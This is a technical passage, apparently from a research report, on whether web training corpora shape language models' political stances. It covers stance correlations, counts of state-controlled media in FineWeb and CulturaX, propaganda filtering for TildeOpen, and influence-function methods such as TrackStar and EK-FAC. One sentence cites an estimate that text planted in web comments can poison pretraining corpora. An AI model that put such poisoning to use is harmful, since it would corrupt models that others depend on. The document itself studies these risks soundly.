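Such errors tend to push a score towards zero. If a classifier confuses support with opposition in a fraction *e* of documents, equally in both directions, the measured score is the true one multiplied by (1 − 2*e*). With *e* at 15%, a true score of −0.40 would appear as −0.28. Mistaking neutral documents for partisan ones also pulls the score towards zero. Classifier errors may therefore be part of the reason the corpus's measured stance on law and order is weak.

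### Correlating the corpus with the model

Each model also has eight stance scores, based on its answers to policy statements. Ceron and colleagues calculated the correlation between these scores and those of a dataset the model was trained on.

| Model | Dataset | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 (pretraining) | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 (midtraining) | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
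| Olmo 3 after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning conversations | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after preference optimization | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, final version | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb (pretraining) | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile (pretraining) | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The headline correlation of 0.88 is the average of these seven rows. Five of them belong to one model family, so the average rests on less independent evidence than it seems to. The intervals are wide because there are only eight issues, though Ceron and colleagues call most of them tight. Falcon2's result is compatible with anything from a moderate relationship to a nearly perfect one. Pythia's is not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the number of unusable answers it gave.

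The way the issues are worded also raises the correlation. Support is the left-wing position on four of them, including environmental protection, and the right-wing position on the other four, including restrictive migration policy. Any left-leaning corpus and any left-leaning model will therefore both tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest.

Suppose, for example, that a corpus scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 on the first four of eight issues, and a model scores 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. On the other four, each gets the same scores with minus signs. Within each group of four, the strength of the corpus's stance is uncorrelated with the strength of the model's, yet the correlation across all eight issues is 0.90. A correlation of 0.88 may therefore show little more than that both the corpus and the model lean left. A stricter test would be to reword every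 issue so that support is always the left-wing position, and then check whether the model leans furthest left on the same issues as the corpus.

Even that test could not show which corpus a model learned from when the corpora correlate at 0.96. The Pile and RefinedWeb differ significantly from Olmo 3's data on foreign policy and economic policy, so a researcher could look for matching differences between the models on those topics. The datasets do not differ significantly on law and order, so this comparison would not help there.

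Ceron and colleagues note that the correlation rises only slightly with fine-tuning, from 0.91 after pretraining to 0.96, and suggest that pretraining already establishes the match. The intervals for the two figures overlap almost completely, and the comparison covers only Olmo 3. How values change from stage to stage is a separate question that requires testing the checkpoints.

### Why law and order is a poor guide to obedience

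The classifier's instructions define law and order as "policing, criminal justice, public safety, surveillance". This topic overlaps with Altemeyer's authoritarian aggression, since much of the debate is about how harshly to punish, but it barely overlaps with submission. Someone who wants longer prison sentences may also want courts to restrain the president, and a pacifist who opposes prisons may believe that citizens should obey every law.

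A few of the 19 questionnaire statements behind the law-and-order issue concern limits on the state. One proposes restricting the secret services' power to track people online, and agreement with it counts against law and order. The score combines such statements with others about crime, so a model whose answers favor both strict sentences and weak secret services could score near zero.

The scores for law and order are small in both the documents and the model's answers. This match provides almost no evidence that the corpus shaped the model, because two values near zero will match whatever their causes. Leaving out any single issue, including law and order, hardly changes the correlations for Olmo 3.

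On law and order, a clearer stance in the training data did not go with a clearer stance in the model's answers. Pythia was the only model with more than a very weak stance, yet its pretraining corpus, the Pile, is statistically indistinguishable from the others on this issue. Pythia's many invalid answers may explain the mismatch. Olmo 3's preference data has a significantly stronger stance than its pretraining data, but the model trained on it took hardly any position. This could be because preference data pairs a better answer with a worse one, and training makes the worse one less likely. A count that pooled the two would not measure what the training rewards.

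In 2024, Ceron and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and the two larger sizes of Llama 2 tended to favour law and order, even though they leaned left on welfare and the environment. If large web corpora are as alike as the correlation of 0.96 suggests, pretraining data does not readily explain why those models favoured law and order and Olmo 3 does not. Post-training might explain the difference, or it might come from the method, since the 2024 study counted only statements on which a model's answers stayed consistent after rewording. Meta and OpenAI have not published their corpora, so outsiders cannot check whether the pretraining data differed.

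None of this shows that models or the web are neutral about obedience. A corpus could be evenly divided on policing and still contain ten times as many texts in favor of respecting lawful government as texts in favor of defying it.

### Supreme Court cases and the C4 corpus

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) used questions somewhat closer to the subject of authority. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases from an opinion survey that asked the public whether they agreed with each ruling. Eight models each answered the same questions 30 times.

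The researchers searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords from each case. The search for *Baze v. Rees*, on lethal injection, returned 206 documents from Dolma. Llama 3 70B then rated each document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5, and on a small hand-labelled sample its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's. Searching by keyword finds rare material that a random sample would miss, but it finds only texts that use the chosen words. The number of usable documents ranged from 57, for a case on police entering private property without a warrant, to about 2,000.

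The answers of the two Olmo models, an earlier generation than Olmo 3, correlated with their own corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. These figures are lower than those of Ceron and colleagues, but they are based on 32 data points instead of eight. Xu and colleagues conclude that models reflect their training data more than public opinion. They compared the correlations with the Williams test, because an ordinary test would misjudge the gap between two correlations that use the same model answers. For GPT-4o and both Olmo models, the match with three of the corpora was significantly closer than the match with any group of people. The match was not significantly closer for Llama 3 70B, whose answers correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, an open corpus that stood in for its training data, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents.

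GPT-4o's result weakens the causal reading. OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained GPT-4o on, yet the model matched Dolma, RedPajama and a third corpus, OSCAR, as did all but two of the other models. A match with a corpus therefore doesn't prove that a model learned from it. Training on a corpus doesn't guarantee a match either, since T0 was trained on a version of the web corpus C4 but had no significant correlation with C4.

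Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the Olmo models' answers and their post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found a very high correlation for Olmo 3. The search method probably explains much of this difference. One post-training dataset had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the other for only 10.

Several of the cases concern limits on power. *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* was about trials of suspected terrorists at Guantanamo Bay, and *Trump v. Vance* was about whether state prosecutors could obtain a president's tax records. Xu and colleagues report one correlation for all 32 cases, so the correlation for these cases alone is unknown. A reanalysis would also have to change the scoring, because agreeing with the Court means limiting the president in *Hamdan* but giving the president more control over an agency in *Seila Law v. CFPB*.

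*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examines 15 political topics in C4. With enough documents, an ordinary test will detect even a trivial lean, so the paper uses equivalence testing to check whether the lean is small enough to count as balance. C4 leaned left on social and cultural topics such as abortion and gender equality and was fairly balanced on economic ones. *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary by the consulting company OwnYourAI, lists left-leaning positions on topics closer to state power, including support for civil liberties and opposition to the death penalty.

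The same summary reports that the stances in C4 correlate with the answers of two small models, at 0.56 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is statistically significant, and 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B, which is not. These figures are second-hand, and C4 is again only a stand-in for the models' real training data. If the figures are right, they suggest that the correlation between corpus and answers is lower than 0.88 when a study covers more topics.

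### Coding a corpus for submission to authority

The same procedure could measure attitudes to obedience, but it would need a different filter at the start. In the first version of their study, Ceron and colleagues carried only documents marked left or right into the later steps. A sermon telling citizens to honour their rulers, with no partisan language, would be neutral under those rules and would drop out. Documents about obedience can also receive quite different codes from documents about crime:

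| Invented document | Law and order | Submission to authority |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial demanding longer sentences for burglary | Support | Not discussed |
| Sermon telling citizens to honour their rulers | Not discussed | Support |
| Essay praising people who refused military service | Not discussed | Oppose |
| Column urging people to obey the police while Parliament cuts police powers | Oppose | Support |
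| News report that residents complied with a curfew | Neutral | Neutral, with obedience taken for granted |

The last row needs its own code, because such reports could lead a model to treat compliance as normal even though they don't argue for it. The coding model should also record whose authority is at issue and whether the author holds the view or is quoting it. Otherwise a history book that reproduces a dictator's speech would count as support for him.

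A random sample would probably contain too few usable documents. Suppose one document in 1,000 discusses obedience and a third of those take a side. A sample of 200,000 would then yield about 67 usable documents, and the stance score would have a margin of error of about ±0.24. Reducing that to ±0.05 would require roughly 1,500 usable documents. The auditor could find them by searching for text similar to questionnaire items on submission and to their opposites, as Ceron and colleagues did with policy statements to build their test set. A random sample of the remaining documents would show how much the search had missed.

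Human coders should then label pages from the corpus, including blogs, sermons and fiction as well as news. Removing the names of outlets and authors from some of the pages would show whether the classifier relies on the text or the source. Researchers should report error rates separately for supporting and opposing documents, because a classifier that misses more of one side will shift the score. Coders with different politics would also help. In an example from the OwnYourAI summary, a language model rated one tax reform editorial's support for higher taxes under four political personas, and the ratings ranged from −0.8 to 0.5.

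Eight broad issues are too few for the comparison with the model. Using forty narrower questions, on topics such as obeying police, courts, presidents and wartime orders, would narrow the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.88 to between 0.78 and 0.94. All of them should be scored in the same direction, from defiance to obedience, so that a general lean cannot produce a high correlation by itself. The auditor should also compare the model with corpora it was not trained on. A closer match with its own training corpus would be better evidence than a high correlation alone, provided the corpora differ enough on obedience.

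Finally, the audit should record who published each document, since a government may have written the texts that recommend obeying it. Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb keep web addresses that make this possible. The Pile does not, so an audit of Pythia's corpus would have to identify official text from its wording.

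## How much government-controlled media web corpora contain

An investigator can search a corpus for government-controlled media by web domain or by wording. Counting the pages that come from a list of outlets' domains takes little effort and works in any language, but it misses copies of state articles on other sites. Searching for long stretches of text that match known state articles finds copies on any site, but only of articles the investigator has already collected.

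### Matching web domains

The largest count of state media articles identified by web address comes from *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), which extracted the WorldStateMedia dataset from two open corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. FineWeb contains English pages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2013 and 2025, and FineWeb-2 covers other languages up to 2024. The researchers took their outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates state and public media on funding, governance and editorial control. A language model proposed web addresses for each outlet's newspapers, channels and agencies, and the researchers checked them by hand. The final 1,183 addresses yielded 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

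The Monitor uses seven labels, which Li and colleagues merged into "controlled" and "independent". The controlled group is broad, with three classes that State Media Monitor's *2025 State Media Study* (2025) defines as outlets fully subordinated to the state, state-owned outlets whose content the authorities shape through the outlets' governance, and private outlets that depend on government contracts or advertising. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Global Findings of State Media Monitor 2025 Published* (2025) reports that 512 of the 606 outlets in that year's survey were captured or controlled, and only 19 reached the most independent class.

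State media made up 0.36% of FineWeb's English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Over the same period, controlled outlets went from 39% to 93% of those state media pages. The second figure sounds like a flood of propaganda, but multiplying the published percentages gives a different picture:

| Snapshot | State media, share of all English pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of all English pages | Independent outlets, share of all English pages |
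|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2013 | 0.36% | 39% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 64% | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets supplied only slightly more of the English text in 2025 than in 2013, and less than half as much as in 2017. The main change since 2017 is that independent broadcasters have almost disappeared from the crawl.

These are shares of all pages, including online shops and recipe pages. Li and colleagues note that a share of news pages would be more appropriate, but they did not calculate one. They also warn that countries whose state media is mostly radio and television, such as India, are underrepresented or missing.

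The count also includes repeated articles, because FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each snapshot but not across snapshots. An article that stays online for years can therefore appear many times. Counting each web address once reduces the number of English articles from 79 million to 21 million, so each appears almost four times on average. Training on all of FineWeb would include those copies, but Olmo 3's training would exclude most of them because its developers deduplicated across snapshots. The FineWeb percentages are therefore only a rough guide to Dolma 3.

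### Why independent outlets disappeared from the crawl

Li and colleagues use page counts to infer why the controlled share jumped. In 2016, controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady. In the latest jump, independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less, which they attribute to publishers blocking web crawlers. Most of that jump came in two steps, with the controlled share rising from 70% to 81% between the last snapshot of 2023 and the first of 2024, and from 85% to 91% in early 2025.

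The timing fits what is known about news sites in general. A site's owner can list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which crawlers obey voluntarily. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, which collects the pages FineWeb is built from.

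The study did not examine state media separately, so it supports the explanation only indirectly. Old robots.txt files for the largest independent broadcasters could provide a direct check, by showing whether the broadcasters' pages disappeared from web corpora when the files changed.

It is less clear why controlled outlets stay open to crawlers. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned media have escaped the financial pressures on commercial news and often leave their articles free to read. That can't be the whole explanation, because many of the independent outlets in WorldStateMedia also depend on public funding. Governments that want a foreign audience may have no reason to block readers or crawlers.

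### Old pages with new labels

Li and colleagues applied the Monitor's 2025 labels to pages from every year, so a Voice of America report from 2014 counts as controlled in WorldStateMedia. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* lists the agency, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, as independent from 2022 to 2024 and state-controlled from 2025. The reasons for the change include a March 2025 executive order to dismantle the agency and the appointment of politically aligned leaders.

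The United States has 15.7 million English pages in the dataset, more than any other country, and 58% of them carry the controlled label because of this one agency. That is about 9.2 million pages, compared with 8.3 million for all of Russia's outlets, which makes American broadcasting the largest block of "controlled" English text. Most of it was crawled before the label changed.

The controlled share still rises under the Monitor's 2022 labels, but at a lower level, from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%. State Media Monitor (2024) changed the labels of 14 outlets in 2024, and only two of those changes were improvements. Li and colleagues plan to apply historical labels to the earlier crawls, but the monitoring began only in 2021, so someone would have to label the years before that retrospectively.

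### Languages with little other text

State media matter much more in languages with few web pages. The table gives figures for some FineWeb-2 languages, with the last column again calculated from the other two.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% | 5.2% |
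| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% | 3.1% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% | 0.15% |

The 10.4% figure for Uyghur may combine Chinese government media with outlets critical of the government. Radio Free Asia, which has published in Uyghur and is sharply critical of Beijing, counts as controlled under the 2025 labels. The corpus also has only 166,000 Uyghur pages. About 30,000 of them come from state media, and some of the outlets that published these have no control label. Li and colleagues' tables do not divide a language's pages by outlet, but the dataset is open, so a researcher could check which outlets the Uyghur pages come from.

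Readers can infer little about a page's content from a "government-controlled" label, even when the label is correct. The dataset's sample articles include a South African item about a pop singer's new album and a Qatari report on an English football match, both from countries whose state media all count as controlled. Political articles in controlled outlets don't necessarily favour obedience either. Russia's English-language state media gives more attention to international affairs, including Edward Snowden's asylum, than Ukraine's does. An article attacking American surveillance could well push a model towards supporting limits on state power.

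To test whether such articles can sway a model, Li and colleagues let four models consult state media while answering questions about disputed territories. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the model was reading, most strongly when the articles were in English. They did not test the effect of training on these articles, and a model may treat a document it consults while answering very differently from one it saw once among billions in training.

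### Matching passages

Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for wording from two collections of state-coordinated articles. The first contained about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts written by the central government. The second contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news.

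They split every document into overlapping sequences of five words and measured how many sequences a web page shared with a state article. The measure is cosine similarity, which runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, it reduces to

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

where *s* is the number of shared sequences, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of sequences in the two documents. Waight and colleagues counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. For an article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900, the denominator is 600, so a match requires 120 shared sequences. One copied passage of 124 words would be enough.

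The formula can also miss copies of an article on long archive pages. A page that reproduces the entire 400-sequence article shares 400 sequences with it, but if the page has more than 10,000 sequences in total, the similarity falls below 0.2. In general, a page more than 25 times as long as the article can't match it, even if it contains every word.

To validate the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents and judged whether one had copied from the other or both had copied from a common source. For pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Most matches were partial, and many of the web pages were composites with no single subject. The overall match rate of 1.64% is therefore the share of documents that contain state wording, which is larger than the share that are state articles.

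The rate depends heavily on the subject. Documents that mention football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Among documents with keywords for political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%, with the highest rate for one leader's name. Nearly a quarter of the Chinese text directly relevant to a question about that leader may therefore carry state wording. For tracing a political attitude, the rate for the relevant subject matters more than the average over a whole corpus.

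For comparison, Waight and colleagues matched a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles to CulturaX in the same way. They found matches in 0.13% of documents, about a twelfth of the 1.64% rate for state-coordinated news. The true share of state-influenced text is probably higher than 1.64%, since the two collections of state-coordinated news cover only some of the ways the Chinese state shapes the news. A further test with articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of the main evening television news gave consistently higher match rates, but that material includes ordinary reporting that no official scripted.

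### Where the matching pages came from

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from known Chinese government or news domains, so blocking those domains would leave most of the matches in the corpus. The ten sites with the most matches included Xinhua and a party-owned news site in Beijing, but also a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Together, the ten sites supplied about 21,000 of the 3.1 million matches, or less than 1%.

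Waight and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that some sites have to carry government scripts, which Common Crawl then copies. The other, which they consider more common, is that standardized official language has spread across the Chinese internet. A local office or company describing a party congress will tend to use the official phrases, whether or not anyone told it to. A match is therefore stronger evidence that a page uses official wording than that the government arranged for the page to exist.

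The 12.2% figure is probably too low, because the list of 3,383 news sites and the government domain cannot be complete. Searching for domain names anywhere in a web address can also produce false hits. Neither problem seems likely to change the conclusion that most matches are outside official and news sites.

### Comparing the two counts

If 12% of the 1.64% sits on known domains, then matches on government or news sites make up about 0.2% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. Matching by domain gave a similar figure for FineWeb-2, where state media supply 0.2% of the Chinese pages. This similarity might suggest, though it does not show, that both methods find the same official pages and that copies elsewhere are about seven times as common.

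The agreement is suggestive at best and may be a coincidence. The corpora differ in their snapshots, filters and size (CulturaX has 189 million Chinese documents and FineWeb-2 has 636 million). The definitions differ even more. The CulturaX figure covers only pages that have both a known domain and a matching passage, and the domains include government offices and commercial news. The FineWeb-2 figure covers every page from a state media outlet, including sports coverage. When Waight and colleagues applied their domain list to all of Chinese CulturaX without requiring a matching passage, 7.64% of the documents came from those domains, nearly forty times the 0.2%.

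More than half of the Chinese-language state media counted in the FineWeb-2 figure must come from outlets based outside China. Chinese outlets have 419,000 pages across all the languages in FineWeb-2, so they account for at most 0.07% of its Chinese pages. About a quarter of the Chinese-language state media is labeled independent.

A fair comparison would run both methods on the same corpus with the same list of outlets. Until then, the domain counts for other languages are best read as a minimum for the amount of text that originated with state media. Russian or Arabic state news may spread to unrelated sites as widely as Chinese state news does, or hardly at all.

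### Filtering state propaganda out of a corpus

Developers could respond to such counts by removing the text, as the Latvian company Tilde did for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter base model for 34 European languages. Its training data includes CulturaX and FineWeb-2. Tilde first removed pages from blacklisted domains, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026). The blacklist included Russian outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently aimed more at language models than at human readers.

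Blacklists have the same weakness as domain counts and can't stop text that outsiders add to ordinary sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate by simulation that text planted in public web comments can reach training corpora (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*).

Bergmanis and colleagues still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the Russian pages that remained. They sorted the Russian text into 200 topics by vocabulary and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, several times the share that comes from state media domains in FineWeb-2.

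Bergmanis and colleagues justify such a blunt filter by arguing that Russian law punishes opposition to the war in Ukraine and restricts what people may publish about LGBT rights, so even text by private citizens is one-sided on these subjects. But the filter selects by subject regardless of stance, so it would delete an exiled journalist's attack on the Kremlin along with a state agency's defence of it. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may have removed social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

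They did not measure whether any of this changed the model's political stance. Training a second model without the filter would have cost too much, and they ran no evaluation of political bias because they knew of no suitable test for most of their languages. They warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda.

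## Scoring documents with influence functions

Unlike a corpus audit, influence functions can estimate which documents changed a model's answers. They do this without retraining the model. Frank Hampel described the idea in 1974 as a way to measure how much a single observation affects a statistical estimate, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

### Deriving the formula

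Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimize the average loss over *N* documents. The loss of a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, so improbable texts have a high loss. The same definition applies to answers, so if the probability of the answer "obey" falls from 0.40 to 0.35, its loss rises from 0.92 to 1.05.

Suppose that one document, *z*, counts for slightly more in training than the others, and call its extra weight ε. The best parameters now depend on ε:

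$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

Setting ε to 1/*N* amounts to adding a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/*N* amounts to removing the document. At the minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. Writing *J* for the average loss and ∇ for the gradient (the list of slopes, one per parameter), this means

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\varepsilon))=0$$

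Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 shows how fast the parameters move as the document gains weight:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

*H* is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column per parameter. Each entry measures how quickly the slope of the training loss with respect to one parameter changes as another parameter changes. Large entries mean that the training data as a whole tightly constrains the parameters.

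By the chain rule, multiplying this movement by the gradient of an answer's loss gives the change in that loss. For a removal, ε is −1/*N*, which cancels the minus sign. The loss of answer *q* therefore changes by about 1/*N* times

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

This is the influence score. From right to left, the document's gradient is the push the document gives the parameters, the inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters, and the answer's gradient converts that change into an effect on the answer.

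A positive score means that removing the document would raise the answer's loss, so the document supported the answer. A negative score means it worked against the answer. Publications differ on the sign. Koh and Liang's formula starts with a minus because, as *Under the Influence* explains, it describes adding weight to a document instead of removing it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) also starts with a minus, but it measures the answer's log-probability instead of its loss, which reverses the sign again. The definition in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* gives a supporting document a negative score when the behaviour being measured is the probability of an answer. Users of unfamiliar software can check its sign convention by scoring a copy of the answer itself, which should get a positive score.

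### An example with one parameter

In a toy example, a model with a single parameter θ is trained on four "documents", the numbers −1, 0, 0 and 3. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(*x* − θ)², the best θ is the mean, 0.5.

The gradient of a document's loss is θ − *x*, which for the last document is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. This gradient rises by 1 whenever θ rises by 1, so *H* = 1. The parameter therefore moves at a rate of −1 × (−2.5) = 2.5 as the document gains weight. Removing the document means ε = −¼, so the predicted change is 2.5 × (−¼) = −0.625. Retraining without it gives θ = −0.333, the mean of −1, 0 and 0, so the actual change is −0.833.

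The formula underestimates the change in θ because it treats that change as linear in ε. In this model the exact change is 2.5ε / (1 + ε), where 1 + ε is the total weight of the data. Removing a quarter of the data reduces this weight to 0.75. The removal eliminates the document's gradient and also a quarter of the curvature that limits how far θ moves, so θ changes by −0.625 / 0.75 = −0.833 rather than the predicted −0.625.

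With billions of documents, this error is negligible when a single document is removed, but it reappears when a group is removed. Removing both 3 and one of the zeros changes the mean by −1.0, while the predictions for removing each separately add up to −0.5. Sermons on obedience, for example, may be a tiny share of a corpus but supply much of the curvature in the few directions that matter for a question about obedience. Adding up their individual scores could considerably understate their joint effect.

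A full influence score also requires an answer, which in this example is the number 1. The answer's loss is 0.125 and its gradient is −0.5. The last document's score is (−0.5) × 1 × (−2.5) = 1.25, so it supports the answer. Each zero scores −0.25, and −1 scores −0.75. Dividing 1.25 by four, the number of documents, predicts that removing the last document will raise the answer's loss by 0.31, but retraining without it raises the loss by 0.76. Retraining without each document in turn still ranks them in the same order as their scores. Researchers mostly use influence scores to rank documents.

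### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss. Large models violate this assumption because many different parameter settings fit the data equally well and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Researchers therefore substitute a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature, and add a small constant called damping to its diagonal to make it invertible.

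Grosse and colleagues explain that, with this repair, the score approximates how the finished model would change if training continued a little on the document, with a penalty keeping the parameters and outputs close to where they were. It no longer approximates the effect of retraining without the document. They tested their scores against this new quantity but left open how well it represents real training. Because the method treats the model as roughly linear around its final state, they expect it to miss changes that require many parts of the model to reorganize together.

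The score also uses only the final parameters, so it doesn't reflect when the model saw a document. Chang and colleagues suspect that very common facts, which a model learns early, produce only small gradients by the end of training. The idea that citizens should normally obey the law may be just as common. If so, the documents that taught it could receive low scores because the model had learned it thoroughly by the end of training.

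### Why nobody computes exact scores

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries. No computer can store that table, let alone invert it.

The other obstacle is the documents' gradients, each of which has as many entries as the model has parameters. A program can multiply the inverse Hessian by the answer's gradient once and reuse the result for every document, but it still needs each document's gradient. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing these gradients for a whole corpus takes as much compute as pretraining, and that a simple implementation would repeat the work for every new question. Practical methods therefore approximate the Hessian, shrink the gradients, score only part of the corpus, or combine these measures.

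### Gradient similarity

The simplest approximation ignores curvature by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score is then the dot product of the two gradients, or their cosine similarity if each gradient is first scaled to length 1. This approach derives from TracIn, a 2020 method that sums these dot products over several checkpoints, weighting each by the checkpoint's learning rate. *Under the Influence* uses only the final checkpoint. The only preparation gradient similarity requires is computing one gradient per document, so it takes the least computation of the common methods.

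Comparing gradients by dot product alone ignores the curvature of the loss, which can change how documents rank. Suppose that one parameter controls the question-and-answer format and another controls the attitude to obedience. If the gradient is (2, 1) for a model's answer, (5, 0) for an online quiz and (0, 3) for a sermon, the dot product with the answer is 10 for the quiz and 3 for the sermon. But millions of pages contain questions and answers, so one more would barely change the format parameter. If the curvature is 100 for the format parameter and 1 for the obedience parameter, dividing by it reduces the quiz's score to 0.1 and leaves the sermon's at 3.

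### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar to search an entire pretraining corpus. It processes every document and every question in the same way:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss. For a question, only the tokens of the answer count.
2. Divide each entry by the typical size of the gradient for that parameter, which the training software has already estimated.
3. Multiply by a random matrix that compresses billions of entries to 65,536 while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients.
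4. Shrink the components that many gradients share, using an average taken partly from the corpus and partly from the questions.
5. Scale the result to length 1, so that long documents with large gradients do not crowd out the rest.

The influence score is the dot product of the two results. The second and fourth steps together stand in for the inverse Hessian.

The most demanding step is one pass over the corpus to compute and store the compressed gradients. Chang and colleagues did this for an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages it had trained on. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes, but would have taken more than 10 million terabytes uncompressed. Once the index exists, a new question only requires computing its gradient and comparing it with the stored ones. An index of the 3.87 billion documents in Dolma 3's mix would take about 920 terabytes if each document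 took as much space as one of those passages, and more if long documents needed several entries.

The fourth step needs care in a political study. Chang and colleagues included the questions in the average because their factual questions followed templates, and documents that merely resembled a template kept ranking high. They tuned the average to reduce about 1,000 components typical of the questions. If every question is about obedience, those components may include obedience, and TrackStar would suppress the signal the investigator is looking for. Adding questions in the same format on unrelated subjects should reduce this risk.

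### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stays closest to the original formula. Grosse and colleagues used it on models of up to 52 billion parameters, when the largest model in any previous influence study had 300 million.

EK-FAC ignores all links between layers, which breaks the Hessian into one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient is a product of the signal entering the layer and the error signal that flows back through it. EK-FAC treats these signals as independent and replaces the block with two small tables, one for each signal. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the block has about 4.5 quadrillion entries, while the two tables have 285 million in total. Assuming independence distorts the estimated curvature, so EK-FAC adds an "eigenvalue correction", which plain K-FAC lacks, that measures the curvature again along the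 main directions of the two tables. Grosse and colleagues scored influence only through the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, and left out the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another.

A researcher has to fit these tables only once per model. After that, nearly all the computation goes into the documents' gradients, which are too large to store in full. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this. In one, they used a keyword search to pick the 10,000 passages closest in vocabulary to the question, and scored only those. This takes little computation but can miss documents that make a similar point in different words. In the other, they compressed the gradients of the questions instead of the documents, kept many questions in memory, and computed each document's gradient once for all of them. They scanned at least 10 million passages of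 512 tokens this way, or about 5 billion tokens, which was only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

| Method | Replacement for the Hessian | Preparation | Cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | None | None | One gradient per document, which the researcher can compress and reuse |
| TrackStar | Average products of compressed gradients | One pass over the training gradients | One compressed gradient per document, reusable for any question |
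| EK-FAC, as Grosse and colleagues used it | Two small tables per layer, with a correction | Two passes over the data used for fitting | A full gradient per document for each new batch of questions |

Later software also compresses the gradients in K-FAC so that researchers can reuse them. *Under the Influence* applies all three approaches with compressed gradients (using plain K-FAC) to samples of about 5 million sentences, for models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. The project took 1,730 processor-hours, including failed runs. In the paper's tests, K-FAC was the most consistent at finding relevant documents and gradient similarity was the least consistent.

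### Asking about obedience

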